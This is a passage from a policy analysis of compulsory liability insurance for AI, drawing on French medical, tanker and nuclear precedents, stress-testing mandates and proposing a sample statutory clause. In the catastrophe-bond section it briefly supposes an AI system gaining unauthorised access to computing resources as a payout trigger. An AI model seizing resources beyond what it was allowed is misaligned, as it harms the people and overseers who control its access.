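The 2006 threat looks more like a tactic. The mutual MACSF, one of the main insurers of obstetricians, announced that it would cancel all their policies at the end of the year and greatly increase its prices. The average premium was then about EUR 14,000, and the insurers' federation put the break-even level at EUR 27,000. Bras and colleagues did not find the supporting data fully convincing, and two competitors with about 45% of the market considered current premiums adequate. The government still responded to the announcement by increasing its premium subsidy. The inspectors advised it not to base policy on the figures of the most alarmist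 insurer.

Parliament later added a precaution in a law of January 2007, which keeps medical cover in force for three months after an insurer gives notice that it is ending a policy. This gives a doctor time to find another insurer or apply to the bureau, and makes sudden cancellation less useful as a threat.

The tanker insurers gained much less from refusing. They had opposed the guarantee since 1991, and the Coast Guard imposed it anyway. The International Group, which represents the clubs, was still arguing their case in June 1996, when it submitted statements for a congressional hearing recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility* (1996). Within months, three clubs' managers were helping to build SIGCo. The clubs may have had sincere reasons to avoid direct claims, but once shipowners could buy the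 guarantee elsewhere, refusing to sign it no longer put pressure on the government.

A legislator facing a similar threat over AI should therefore ask which term insurers object to, and whether they would sell cover without it. If they name a term, as the French insurers and the clubs did, the legislator can negotiate over it. If they would refuse whatever the law said, changing it will not bring them back. The legislator also needs claims data to judge whether a demand is reasonable. French inspectors complained in 2004 and again in 2007 that such data was lacking.

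### Why AI would be harder

These four risks had long claims histories and many policyholders. British employers had been buying compulsory cover for three decades. France had about 110,000 doctors, roughly 10,000 of them in the worst-affected specialties, and when an insurer left that market, the others knew what kind of accident they would be covering. Frontier AI, by contrast, has only a few developers and almost no claims.

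The contrast is smaller than it looks, however, because Jeannet and colleagues could not compile reliable statistics on medical claims. Insurers recorded these claims together with other liability business, and court records did not match insurers' files. A long claims history is useful only if someone has kept separate figures. Insurers could start keeping separate figures for AI with the first policies.

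The French case is most relevant to companies that deploy AI. The government planned to require doctors to carry at least EUR 3 million of cover per claim, close to the EUR 2 million in the European Parliament's 2020 draft. That draft would also have let injured people claim for 30 years, the same period that French insurers had refused to keep covering. A legislature that copied the draft would repeat a known mistake unless it also specified which insurer pays for late claims and for how long.

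None of the four cases is a good precedent for a frontier developer that needs a $2 billion limit. The pool that insures American nuclear plants is a closer one. In the tanker case, new guarantors did appear very close to the deadline, but they were adding a guarantee to insurance that the clubs already provided, and AI developers have no such clubs.

Governments also had strong reasons to rescue these activities. France could not do without the clinics that performed most of its surgery, and American states did not want their petrol stations to close. But a city whose street-sweeping contractor loses its insurance can go back to human drivers, so a legislature might let that contractor close, and might do the same with many other small companies that use AI. The historical record may make rescues look more common than they were, because a shortage that closed a minor trade would have left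 fewer official reports than one that threatened hospitals.

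## Testing the proposals against a price spike and a loss of cover

A fivefold rise in premiums would push some small European operators out of business, but most firms could still comply with the law. If every insurer excluded AI, almost every firm under the same mandates would be in breach, including developers rich enough to pay most claims themselves. If insurers lowered their coverage limits, the frontier mandates would be affected most, because they require the most cover.

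These results come from three hypothetical scenarios, which are not forecasts. In the first, premiums rise fivefold and insurers keep selling the same policies. In the second, the highest coverage limits on sale fall to a tenth of their former level. In the third, every insurer excludes AI at the next renewal.

Each test starts with a market in which every firm can comply. Before the shock, European operators can buy limits of up to EUR 50 million and frontier developers up to $3 billion. This assumption favors the frontier mandates, because no insurer is known to sell as much AI cover today as they require. The 2020 draft requires EUR 2 million per operation for injuries, if its ceiling is read as shared among victims. The AI Liability Directive never led to a mandate, so the test assumes one with the same limit that applies only to professional operators and lets victims claim directly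 from the insurer. Weil's minimum is again an assumed $1 billion, and Trout's is $2 billion.

| Mandate | Premiums rise fivefold | Limits fall to a tenth | Every insurer excludes AI | Who can change the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | Operators that can pay comply, and some small ones close | Contractors comply, but their software supplier may not | All operators are in breach, except any with a qualifying fund | The Commission can only take a system off the list, with six months' delay |
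| Mandate after the directive's review | The same | The same | All operators are in breach, or none if the mandate is not yet law | Parliament and the Council, unless the new law delegates the power |
| Weil, $1 billion | Rich developers comply | Every developer is at least $700 million short | Every developer is in breach | The government, which sets the minimum |
| Trout, $2 billion | Rich developers comply | Every developer is at least $1.7 billion short, unless a mutual fills the gap | Every developer is in breach, unless a mutual or pool keeps selling | The legislature, which could also force insurers into a pool |

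### A contractor with EUR 5 million in revenue

Suppose the street-sweeping contractor has annual revenue of EUR 5 million and pays EUR 20,000 for its EUR 2 million limit. The premium is 1% of the limit, within the 0.3 to 3% that Trout gives as typical for technology companies' errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims over faulty work. After the price spike, the contractor pays EUR 100,000, and the premium rises from 0.4% to 2% of revenue.

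Whether it survives depends on its margin. If it made a profit of EUR 250,000 before the spike, it still makes EUR 170,000. If it made EUR 75,000, it now loses EUR 5,000. Raising its prices by 1.6% would recover the extra cost, but the city may have fixed the price for several years, and a competitor with human drivers doesn't need the policy. CSIS reports that more than two-thirds of corporate insurance buyers would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover, but the increase in this example is 400%.

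The contractor could try to avoid the premium by setting up its own fund, if a court accepted that as one of the draft's undefined "voluntary corporate insurance funds". A fund of EUR 2 million would equal 40% of the contractor's yearly revenue and, at a 10% cost of capital, would cost EUR 200,000 a year to hold, twice the premium. At the same cost of capital, a contractor with EUR 500 million in revenue could hold a fund ten times as large for 0.4% of its revenue a year, the share that the small contractor paid for insurance before the spike.

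### When the policy no longer satisfies the law

If limits fall to a tenth, the contractor can still buy EUR 5 million of cover and needs only EUR 2 million. Its software supplier is worse off because one defective update could reach thousands of sweepers. A limit of EUR 5 million covers two accidents at the injury ceiling, and a third would exhaust it. Whether the supplier is in breach depends on how a court interprets "adequate".

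The contractor could also have too little cover without noticing. CSIS describes insurers that cover AI losses but cap the payout at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. If the contractor has a EUR 10 million policy that pays at most 10% of that limit for AI losses, it has only EUR 1 million of the cover it needs, although its certificate shows EUR 10 million.

If every insurer excludes AI, the contractor is in breach from its next renewal, and the draft that Voss prepared and Parliament amended gives officials almost no way to help. The Commission may delete a type of system from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a high risk, but a loss of cover does not make street sweepers safer. If the Commission deleted them anyway, the change would take effect six months later, provided neither Parliament nor the Council objected, and until then the contractor would have to stop work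 or operate illegally.

Removing sweepers from the list would also end strict liability for them. An injured pedestrian could still bring a claim based on presumed fault, but the contractor could defeat it by proving that it had taken care. The Commission therefore couldn't suspend the duty to insure without also weakening victims' claims. Its power to amend the list lasts five years and the draft has no clause renewing it, so removing sweepers after that would require new legislation.

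Suppose the contractor keeps its sweepers running without insurance, and one injures a pedestrian, who is owed EUR 600,000 in compensation. If the contractor has only EUR 400,000, the pedestrian can pursue the software supplier for the remaining EUR 200,000, but the supplier has lost its insurance too. Under Article 12(1), neither operator can claim a contribution from the other until the pedestrian has been fully compensated. If both run out of money before then, the pedestrian bears the shortfall.

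### What waiting for the review would change

The AI Liability Directive contained no duty to insure, so the contractor with the thin margin could have dropped its EUR 100,000 policy in a price spike and kept operating. Anyone it later injured would have borne the loss if it couldn't pay.

The effect of a withdrawal would depend on when insurers withdrew. On the timetable used earlier, the review would have been due in 2033. If insurers had excluded AI in 2031, the Commission could have decided against a mandate, assuming its monitoring had picked up the exclusions. If they had excluded it in 2037, after a mandate had taken effect, operators would have been in the same position as under the 2020 draft. Letting victims claim directly from the insurer would help only those whose accidents were covered by a policy.

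Postponing the mandate protects operators only from an insurance shortage that comes before it takes effect. The eventual law would have to provide for any later shortage, and Article 5 did not ask the Commission to consider such a provision.

### A developer that is $700 million short

Weil's mandate would require a frontier developer to hold $1 billion of cover. If the market shrinks from $3 billion to $300 million, a developer that buys all the available cover is still $700 million short. That $300 million of cover is about what OpenAI reportedly holds now.

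A developer with $20 billion in cash could set aside the missing $700 million. If its capital costs 10% a year and the money earns 4% in safe investments, the fund would cost a net $42 million a year. The fund would protect victims, but it would not satisfy a law that specifically requires insurance, or provide the outside check that Weil wants. A developer with $900 million in cash would have to set aside more than three-quarters of it, even if the law allowed such a fund.

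If every insurer excludes AI, each developer becomes non-compliant when its policy ends. A developer whose policy expires in January would have to stop 11 months before a competitor whose policy expires in December, regardless of which was safer. Weil also proposes that insurers reassess a developer before a new frontier training run, so the run could trigger the loss of cover. He does not specify a penalty for being uninsured or say whether the developer would have to stop training new models, stop serving existing ones, or both.

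The government sets the minimum coverage under Weil's scheme and could lower it to $300 million. Every developer able to buy that much would then comply, but insurers would have $700 million less at stake in each developer's safety.

Trout's mandate requires $2 billion of cover, so the same fall in limits leaves a developer $1.7 billion short on the commercial market. He relies instead on a mutual or a compulsory pool. If five developers each put $400 million into a mutual, it could pay one full claim even if every commercial insurer and reinsurer left. A mutual also returns surplus premiums to its members, so a price spike costs them less in years without a claim.

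After one $2 billion claim, however, the mutual would be empty. All five developers, including the four that had caused no accident, would be in breach until they refilled it. Trout also requires a strong credit rating. A mutual with five customers, similar risks and no reinsurance might lose that rating before anyone made a claim, and its policies would then no longer meet the requirement, even though it was still willing to sell them.

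### Who pays victims, and who stays careful

For victims, the defendant's wealth matters more than which mandate applies. The table assumes that the firm keeps operating.

| Scenario | Who pays the victims | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums rise fivefold | The insurer, up to the limit | Stronger if the premium follows the risk |
| Limits fall to a tenth | The insurer first, then the firm if it has the money | Stronger for rich firms, weak for firms that would go bankrupt |
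| Every insurer excludes AI | The firm, as far as its assets go | The same split, with no insurer checking the firm |

A price spike can make safety measures worth buying. If better sensors would halve the contractor's premium, they save it EUR 10,000 a year before the spike and EUR 50,000 afterwards, so sensors costing EUR 30,000 a year are worth buying only after the spike. But if the insurer instead adds a flat EUR 80,000 to every customer's premium, the sensors still save only EUR 10,000 and the contractor has no new reason to buy them.

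Trout's 2025 article suggests that insurers may have more money and leverage to demand precautions when prices are high and cover is scarce. But Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about insurers' influence on safety still apply.

A firm that obeys the law and stops operating causes no new accidents, but people it has already injured may go unpaid if its last policy covered only claims made during the policy year.

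### Small firms and competition

Published work on AI insurance mandates discusses competition but apparently doesn't estimate how many firms would leave the market. The nearest evidence is from Texas, where Boomhower found that most of the production affected by the insurance rule moved to larger firms with better environmental records. That concentration was probably good for safety, but insurers in Texas kept selling cover and charged higher premiums to drillers with bad records. After a general withdrawal by insurers, the AI firms still operating would be the ones with the most money, and there is no good evidence that those are also the safest.

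While cover is available, a mandate may even help small firms. Trout argued in 2024 that compulsion keeps premiums down by spreading the risk more widely, which keeps barriers to entry low. Most businesses in the European Commission's consultation opposed strict liability, but the minority that supported a harmonised version also said compulsory cover makes it easier to enter a market, because a predictable premium replaces a large one-off cost. Insurance Europe warned that insurers might be unable to offer affordable cover to the full range of affected producers.

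Whether the law accepts captives determines which firms must stop if insurers withdraw. Trout expects that if captives were allowed, the largest developers would insure themselves and leave the rest "out in the cold", so he would bar them, partly to protect competition. But under that bar, a withdrawal would stop the largest developers too, unless a mutual or pool already existed. If captives were allowed, it would stop only their smaller competitors, which would be less harmful to the economy but worse for competition.

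A mutual also raises a competition problem, since a new developer would have to buy compulsory cover from an insurer that its competitors own. Trout notes that insurers are exempt from much of US federal antitrust law, but the exemption does not cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a newcomer. It could still charge the newcomer a high premium or demand safeguards that only established developers have. His 2024 paper mentions premium regulation as one answer to monopoly pricing, although a price cap set too low could cause the insurer to withdraw.

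CSIS points out that small operators also have little bargaining power to resist contracts that cap what a supplier owes them. The 2020 draft voids agreements that limit a victim's rights, but it does not expressly void limits agreed between two operators. If the contractor pays a pedestrian EUR 600,000 and the software supplier was 70% responsible, the contractor should recover EUR 420,000 from the supplier. But if their contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees of EUR 30,000, and a court upholds the cap, the contractor recovers only EUR 30,000.

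### Low limits, lenient regulators and rich developers

The 2020 draft's EUR 2 million ceiling makes the duty to insure much more resistant to falling limits, as the second scenario shows. It helps less against exclusions, because insurers use them to control losses that accumulate across policies as well as the size of single claims. An insurer with 1,000 sweeper contractors, each with a EUR 2 million limit, could owe EUR 2 billion after one defective update. And if a court read the ceiling as applying to each victim, the contractor would need far more than EUR 2 million in cover.

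Regulators might also tolerate breaches of the insurance requirement. France suspended its penalties for uninsured doctors, and the 2020 draft sets no penalty. Small operators would be hard to catch, since no public register lists them. A handful of frontier developers would be easy to check, so regulators who tolerated their breaches would have to do so openly.

A regulator's tolerance of an uninsured firm does not oblige anyone else to do business with it. CSIS points out that business customers routinely refuse suppliers that cannot prove they have cover. After September 2001, according to Trout's 2026 article, major construction projects stalled because bank loans often required terrorism insurance that developers could no longer buy or afford. In 2012, Western sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, so most major oil ports would not let them dock, and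 Iran's exports fell sharply. A city that requires proof of insurance could likewise cancel the sweeper contract even if the regulator did not enforce its own insurance requirement.

Unofficial tolerance also leaves victims unprotected and favours firms that are willing to operate without cover. A cautious contractor may stop when it loses its cover, and a less scrupulous one that carries on can take its customers. If enforcement differs between member states, contractors in the lenient ones gain the same advantage.

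The last objection is that frontier developers can afford any premium. Weil argues that an industry raising tens of billions of dollars for computing power can pay for the risks it creates, and Trout thinks the major developers could afford even the high premiums he expects. In a price spike they are mostly right. At the rates insurers mentioned to Trout, a fivefold rise would bring the yearly premium for $1 billion of cover to between $300 million and $500 million. A large developer could pay that, though at the top of the range two years of premiums would equal the most the insurer could owe it in one year. The developer would rather keep the money in its own fund if the law allowed it.

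At those prices, a newer developer that had raised $2 billion would spend 15 to 25% of it on one year's premium. Trout suggests that if the mandate extended to smaller developers, the required cover could rise with their activity. That would reduce the burden but leave less cover for the victims of a small company with a dangerous model.

Wealth helps a developer much less once cover is scarce. If insurers will risk only $300 million on the whole industry, the richest developer can outbid the others for all of it and still be $700 million short of the $1 billion minimum. If the government then cut the minimum to $300 million, only that developer could operate legally.

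## Drafting a duty that insurers can keep supplying

If a statute fixes the required amount of cover, every developer can end up in breach when insurers cut their limits. Letting the amount follow the market avoids this but leaves victims with less to claim from. Most drafting choices involve a similar trade-off, because terms that insurers find easier to supply usually cost victims money or give firms less reason to be careful.

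### The required amount and a cap on liability

A drafter has to decide how much cover a firm must hold and whether its liability is capped at the same amount. Parliament's 2020 draft linked the two by requiring insurance "adequate" to the liability cap.

A cap on liability mainly protects the policyholder. It does less to keep insurance available, because the policy limit already restricts what the insurer pays, however much the court awards. A cap does help if the law requires firms to insure everything they might owe, since unlimited liability would then need unlimited cover. The drafter can avoid that problem by stating the required amount of cover separately and leaving liability uncapped, as Faure and Li suggest.

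A low liability cap also weakens a rich developer's incentive to prevent harm, as if it were a judgment-proof firm. Suppose an uninsured developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance per year of causing $10 billion of harm. Halving that chance saves it an expected $50 million a year without a cap, but only $5 million with a cap of $1 billion. A small contractor would behave much the same with or without the cap, because its money would run out before its liability reached the cap.

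A cap is better justified as part of a bargain in which an industry accepts stricter liability and guarantees payment up to a high amount. The US Congress made that bargain with the nuclear industry.

### The Price-Anderson Act

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, insurers would sell at most $60 million of cover for a nuclear accident. Power companies and equipment suppliers indicated they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability. Congress capped liability at $560 million per accident and promised up to $500 million of federal money on top of the insurance.

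In 1975 Congress began replacing the federal share of nuclear accident cover with payments from reactor operators. Each new reactor added to the private cover, which passed $560 million in 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence. That effectively ended the federal promise to cover large reactors, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021).

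The current amounts come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | A pool of insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective payments | Operators of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0 million per reactor | About $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same operators, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
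| Total, which is also the cap on liability | | About $16.3 billion |

Operators owe the retrospective payments only if the harm from an accident exceeds the primary insurance. If an accident caused $5 billion of harm, the insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would share the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. Each operator pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the money would take two years. The operator that caused the accident would pay the same per reactor as the others, so the payments do little to punish carelessness, but they give every operator a reason to care about safety at the worst-run plant.

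The rule for primary cover has the most useful wording for someone drafting an AI insurance duty. The U.S. Code (2018) requires operators of large reactors to hold the "maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms" from private sources. If insurers cut their limits, the required amount can fall and the reactors can keep running. The weakness is that insurers largely decide how much cover operators must hold, and one pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of it.

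In return for the cap, victims do not have to prove fault after an accident that the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". They need to show that the released radioactive material caused their injury or damage, and how much money they lost as a result.

Arceneaux and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have supplied cover without interruption for more than 60 years, and without the cycles that affect most other insurance. The required primary cover rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site at about $1.5 million in 2025, which is 0.3% of the limit. For frontier AI, insurers have mentioned premiums of 6 to 10% of the limit to Trout. The largest nuclear accident covered, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about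 $71 million. No accident has used up the primary layer, so nobody knows how smoothly the retrospective payments would work.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the off-site economic costs of the most extreme accidents, which ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. At the top of that range, the industry would leave about $40 billion unpaid. Congress has committed to reviewing such a case and could tax the operators to help pay, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

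The subsidy's value depends on how likely such an accident is. At a chance of one in a million per reactor per year, the missing $40 billion amounts to $40,000 a year for each reactor. At one in 10,000, it amounts to $4 million, well above the average site premium. Supporters reply that the pool offers victims a surer source of payment than ordinary lawsuits. It may also offer them more money, since a single operator could go bankrupt long before paying $16.3 billion.

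CSIS describes an AI version of the nuclear industry's liability pool, sketched in a July 2026 industry report, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The main difficulty is that the pool would have so few members. For a $20 billion pool, 95 reactors would owe about $210 million each, but five frontier developers would owe $4 billion each. If one of the five went bankrupt, the pool would lose a fifth of its money.

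### A yearly total, and one fault across many policies

A limit per event does not cap what an insurer could lose in a year. The street-sweeping contractor's policy, with its limit of EUR 2 million per event, would be easier to supply if the law also allowed a yearly limit of, say, EUR 6 million, but three accidents could use up that total. The law could require the contractor to restore the yearly total within 30 days of using half of it. That helps only if an insurer will sell more cover to a firm that has just had several accidents.

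A yearly total also does little to limit accumulation. An insurer with 1,000 such contractors could still owe EUR 6 billion after one defective update. If holding capital for the full amount cost 10% a year, the insurer would have to charge each contractor EUR 600,000 a year before adding anything for expected claims.

The law could let an insurer cap its total payments across all its policies for one shared fault. With a cap of EUR 100 million, the capital would cost EUR 10,000 per contractor, which fits within the EUR 20,000 premium assumed earlier. But if the fault caused EUR 2 billion of insured losses, victims would receive only 5% of that amount. Contractors' insurance certificates would not show the cap, so a law that permits shared caps should require insurers to disclose them.

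The sums are much larger for frontier models. In one scenario from a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a single severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. A pool the size of the nuclear industry's would cover only about a sixth of that.

### What counts as one event

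How a law counts events can change the available money as much as the limit does. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the US liability cap for an accident like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of retrospective payments. If the accident counted as a single incident, the cap would be $16.3 billion.

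Parliament's draft left "operation" undefined, which raised the same problem, and the problem affects insurance policies too. A defective update might cause 40 accidents, each with losses of EUR 2 million. If the software supplier's policy has a limit of EUR 2 million per event, it could pay EUR 80 million if each accident counts as an event, but only EUR 2 million if the update counts as a single event.

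The effect reverses for small accidents, because a deductible usually applies to each event. If the 40 accidents cost EUR 50,000 each and the deductible is also EUR 50,000, the insurer pays nothing when they count as separate events and EUR 1.95 million when they count as one.

A workable compromise is to count by fault, but separately for each policyholder. Each contractor then has its own limit for the accidents its sweepers cause. The supplier has one limit per fault, which should be much higher than a contractor's because a single supplier fault can affect many contractors' sweepers. Claims from a widespread fault could still exhaust the supplier's cover.

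Someone also has to decide whether an event qualifies. CSIS wants any catastrophe scheme to define in advance the type of model failure, the loss threshold and the authority that certifies the event. It cites the $1.4 billion dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an "act of war" exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. Merck and the insurers did not settle until January 2024. Qualifying events are easier to identify at reactors, because each reactor has a known location and the NRC oversees them all, while a fault in an AI model could appear in thousands of unrelated businesses.

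### When the harm happens and when the claim arrives

An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the victim claims much later. A claims-made policy covers claims made during the policy year, usually only if the harm happened after a "retroactive date" stated in the policy.

The difference between occurrence and claims-made policies is greatest when insurers withdraw, because under claims-made policies a withdrawal can leave people unprotected for injuries they have already suffered. Suppose a clinic's diagnostic model injures a patient in 2027, insurers exclude AI in 2030, and the patient discovers the cause and claims in 2031. The 2027 insurer pays if it sold the clinic an occurrence policy, but if the clinic had claims-made policies, it has no cover for the claim, although it was insured every year until 2030.

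Insurers stop facing new claims sooner under claims-made policies, which makes these policies easier to supply. Testudo's AI policy already works this way. A drafter could accept them on two conditions. The retroactive date must stay at the day the firm began the insured activity, even if the firm changes insurer. The policy must also include a "tail", an extra period for reporting claims that starts automatically if the firm does not renew. French law requires a five-year tail for doctors in most cases. The firm pays for the tail in its premium, and anyone who claims after the tail ends must rely on the firm's assets.

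The law also needs a deadline for lawsuits. For the most serious nuclear accidents, operators can be required to waive the usual time limits if victims sue within three years of when they knew, or reasonably could have known, of their injury and its cause. In 1966 Congress paired this rule with an outer limit of ten years from the accident, but the current statute no longer includes that limit. An AI insurer would probably want an outer limit. Ten years would be more than enough for most sweeper accidents but might exclude a patient whose illness developed slowly.

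Late claimants also risk finding that earlier ones have taken all the money. If a court finds that nuclear claims may exceed the cap, the U.S. Code generally limits payments to 15% of the cap until the court approves a plan for distributing the rest. The plan must set money aside for injuries that people have yet to discover. This is fairer than paying claims in the order they arrive, but injured people wait longer for their money.

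### Models released before the law

Insurers cannot price liability that a legislature adds after they have sold the policy, so a new duty should apply only to harm that happens after the duty takes effect. People harmed earlier keep the rights they had, but with no guarantee of payment.

That rule does not settle the harder case in which a developer publishes a model's weights in 2027, the duty starts in 2029, and someone uses the model to cause a disaster in 2030. The insurer sets its price before the harm occurs, so the cover is not retroactive in the sense insurers fear most. But the developer cannot recall the weights or add safeguards to every copy, so the insurer has no precautions to reward. Exempting old models would make cover easier to find, but it would leave out systems that may remain in use for years. A lower required limit for these models is probably the better compromise.

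### Starting with claims reports

A legislature can require insurers to report whether their policies cover AI losses before it makes insurance compulsory. According to CSIS, Lloyd's of London introduced a similar requirement for cyber losses in 2019, directing its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded them. The change was phased in from January 2020. A rule like this for AI would show how much cover exists, though some insurers would respond by excluding AI losses that their policies had not previously mentioned.

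To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often AI systems fail, how many failures lead to claims, and what those claims cost. Incident reports show only how often systems fail. CSIS proposes a confidential database of AI incidents for firms to use voluntarily, with compulsory reports for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

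The data will remain thin for some time. If 500 firms report for three years and 15 have a claim, the best estimate is a 1% chance per firm per year, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.6%. Insurers could use that range to price sweeper accidents, with some margin for error, but the same data would be almost no help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe that happens once a century.

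The duty could then start with the best-understood systems, once at least three unrelated insurers offered the required cover. This condition is safer than a fixed date because it prevents a repeat of what happened in France, where insurers left just as cover became compulsory. However, people injured before the duty starts may go uncompensated, and insurers or firms that dislike the duty could delay it by keeping the number of insurers below three.

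### Guarantees, mutuals and bonds

Accepting other forms of security makes a duty less dependent on insurers. Each has its own way of failing.

| Form of security | Whose money pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bank guarantee | The bank's, which it reclaims from the firm | Firms with few assets cannot get one |
| Industry mutual | The members' | One disaster can weaken every member |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors' | It pays only if the event meets the trigger |
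| Captive | The firm's own, plus any reinsurance | No outside check on the risk, unless reinsurers provide one |

Under a guarantee, a bank promises to pay victims if the firm does not. The bank will usually want collateral and may decline to renew, so a firm can lose its guarantee much as it can lose an insurance policy.

Trout suggests that developers could lend their engineers to a mutual, which would help with insurers' shortage of expertise. He cites Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual for reactor owners, as a precedent. The precedent is imperfect because the NRC-required cover it provides pays to clean up the owners' own sites, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public. The shipowners' clubs are a closer precedent because they insure liability to others.

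Members of a mutual could promise to pay after a disaster, as reactor operators do, instead of putting in all the money at the start. This costs them little in years without a disaster. But a major AI accident might reduce the whole industry's revenue just as the payments fell due, and Trout describes start-ups spending capital at extraordinary rates, so some members might be unable to pay. Requiring collateral for part of each promise would reduce that risk but make the mutual more expensive.

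A catastrophe bond brings in investors. Suppose a developer wants $500 million of protection above its first $1 billion of liability:

1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to hold the money.
2. Investors buy $500 million of bonds from the vehicle, which keeps the money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. At 12%, it costs $60 million.
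4. A court orders the developer to pay $1.2 billion for a catastrophe. Because the award exceeds $1 billion, it triggers the bond, and the vehicle releases $200 million towards the compensation.
5. When the bond ends, the investors get back the remaining $300 million. Without a catastrophe, they would have got back all $500 million.

AI Frontiers estimates a coupon of 10 to 14%, consisting of an expected loss of 2% a year plus four to six times that amount for uncertainty. This excludes a surcharge tied to an independent safety index, which would reward careful developers. If five developers each spend about $10 million a year, the bonds would initially provide $350 million to $500 million of cover in total.

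How useful the bond is to victims depends on what triggers a payout. A court award matches what the developer owes, but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing resources, allows a quick payout, but the bond might not pay for a disaster that happens in some other way. Using total AI losses across the industry avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, so that a measurable event locks up the money and a court later confirms who should receive it.

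The vehicle that issues the bond holds the full sum in advance, and a bond lasting several years avoids annual renewal. But investors may hesitate because an AI disaster would probably also lower the value of their technology shares. AI Frontiers rightly argues that a failure to sell the bonds might show that the risk is higher than developers assume, but a developer required to sell them would then be in breach. A bond should therefore count only as part of the required security, and only if its money goes to victims and remains available for late claims.

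### Should a captive count?

A captive, an insurer owned by the developer's own corporate group, can keep the developer in compliance when outside insurers leave. But CSIS calls it a "balance sheet partition" because the money still belongs to the same group.

Trout would bar pure captives, which insure only their parent company. He argues that they are not independent enough to restrain a developer and would do little to correct its overconfidence or its haste to beat competitors. A captive also has less reason to protect its credit rating, because it does not need to attract other customers. These objections arise because no outsider loses money when a captive underestimates the risk, unless the captive buys reinsurance.

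The disagreement depends on what the duty is for. A well-funded captive works nearly as well as a policy for compensating victims, but it adds little if the aim is to make developers more careful. Even then, a ban on captives is worthwhile only if outside insurers would inspect and restrain developers, which Schwarcz and Wolff doubt.

The law could let a captive cover only the part of the requirement that outside insurers will not sell. If the law requires $1 billion and the market offers $300 million, the developer buys the $300 million and puts the other $700 million in its captive. Outside insurers keep some money at risk, and the developer can continue operating. The law should also stop the captive from lending its money back to the developer, since the loan could be worthless if the developer failed. This approach still favours rich developers, and it gives them a reason to argue that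 the cover on sale is unreasonable.

### A sample clause

The following clause combines these choices. The legislature would set the target amount separately for each type of system.

1. An operator of a listed system must hold security, up to the target amount per event, for its legal liability for death, injury and property damage.
2. The operator must buy insurance from unrelated insurers up to the amount that the regulator certifies is available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. It may provide the rest through a guarantee, an approved mutual, a catastrophe bond or a captive.
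3. All harm that one operator's systems cause through the same fault within 72 hours is one event. A policy may have a yearly total of at least three times its limit per event.
4. The security must cover harm that happens after this duty starts, if the victim claims within three years of discovering the harm and its cause, and within ten years of the harm.
5. The target amount does not limit the operator's liability.
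6. Insurers and operators must report AI claims to the regulator from the day this law passes. The duty to hold security starts 12 months after the regulator certifies that at least three unrelated insurers offer cover for that type of system.

The word "reasonable" gives the regulator wide discretion, and a firm facing a fivefold premium would challenge its decision. Defining it as a premium of "no more than 5% of the limit" would be clearer, but would rule out the prices that insurers have mentioned for frontier AI. The 72-hour window suits a bad update, but it would split a fault that causes harm over several months into many events. A victim who claims in the tenth year after an injury may find that the operator has closed, so the regulator would need to check that claims-made policies included a long enough tail.

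The second paragraph is the most vulnerable. If insurers stop selling cover, the certified amount falls to zero and the operator must provide the whole target amount in other ways. A large developer could fund a captive insurer. The contractor with EUR 5 million in revenue probably could not, and it might also be unable to get a bank guarantee or sell a bond. If no approved mutual would insure it, it would have to stop work.

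## Deciding what happens when no insurer will sell

Whether the street-sweeping contractor should have to stop work depends on why insurers refused to cover it. It should stop if its sweepers keep hitting pedestrians. But insurers may have refused only because they have never seen claims data on sweepers, in which case the refusal isn't evidence that this contractor is unsafe.

### A warning or an obstacle?

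Weil welcomes it when an unaffordable premium slows a developer down, while the European Parliament's 2020 resolution treated prohibitive premiums as a problem to avoid. In the CSIS paper, Gregory Allen warns that many companies would view a lack of insurance as nearly equivalent to a legal ban.

Either view can be right, depending on what the premium pays for. Suppose a developer expects a new product to earn $100 million a year before insurance. If the product's expected harm is $150 million a year, a fair premium would exceed its earnings, so the developer would drop it and society would be better off. But if the expected harm is $20 million, the insurer may also have to hold $1 billion of capital in case one fault triggers every policy. A 10% return on that capital would add $100 million to the premium, bringing it to $120 million a year. The developer would then drop the product even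 though its expected earnings exceed its expected harm by $80 million a year.

The capital charge is a real cost, because someone has to pay the $1 billion if the fault occurs. But an insurer has to hold that money beforehand, while a government can borrow it after the disaster. This is the main economic argument for public backstops, and it fails if the expected harm turns out to be $150 million.

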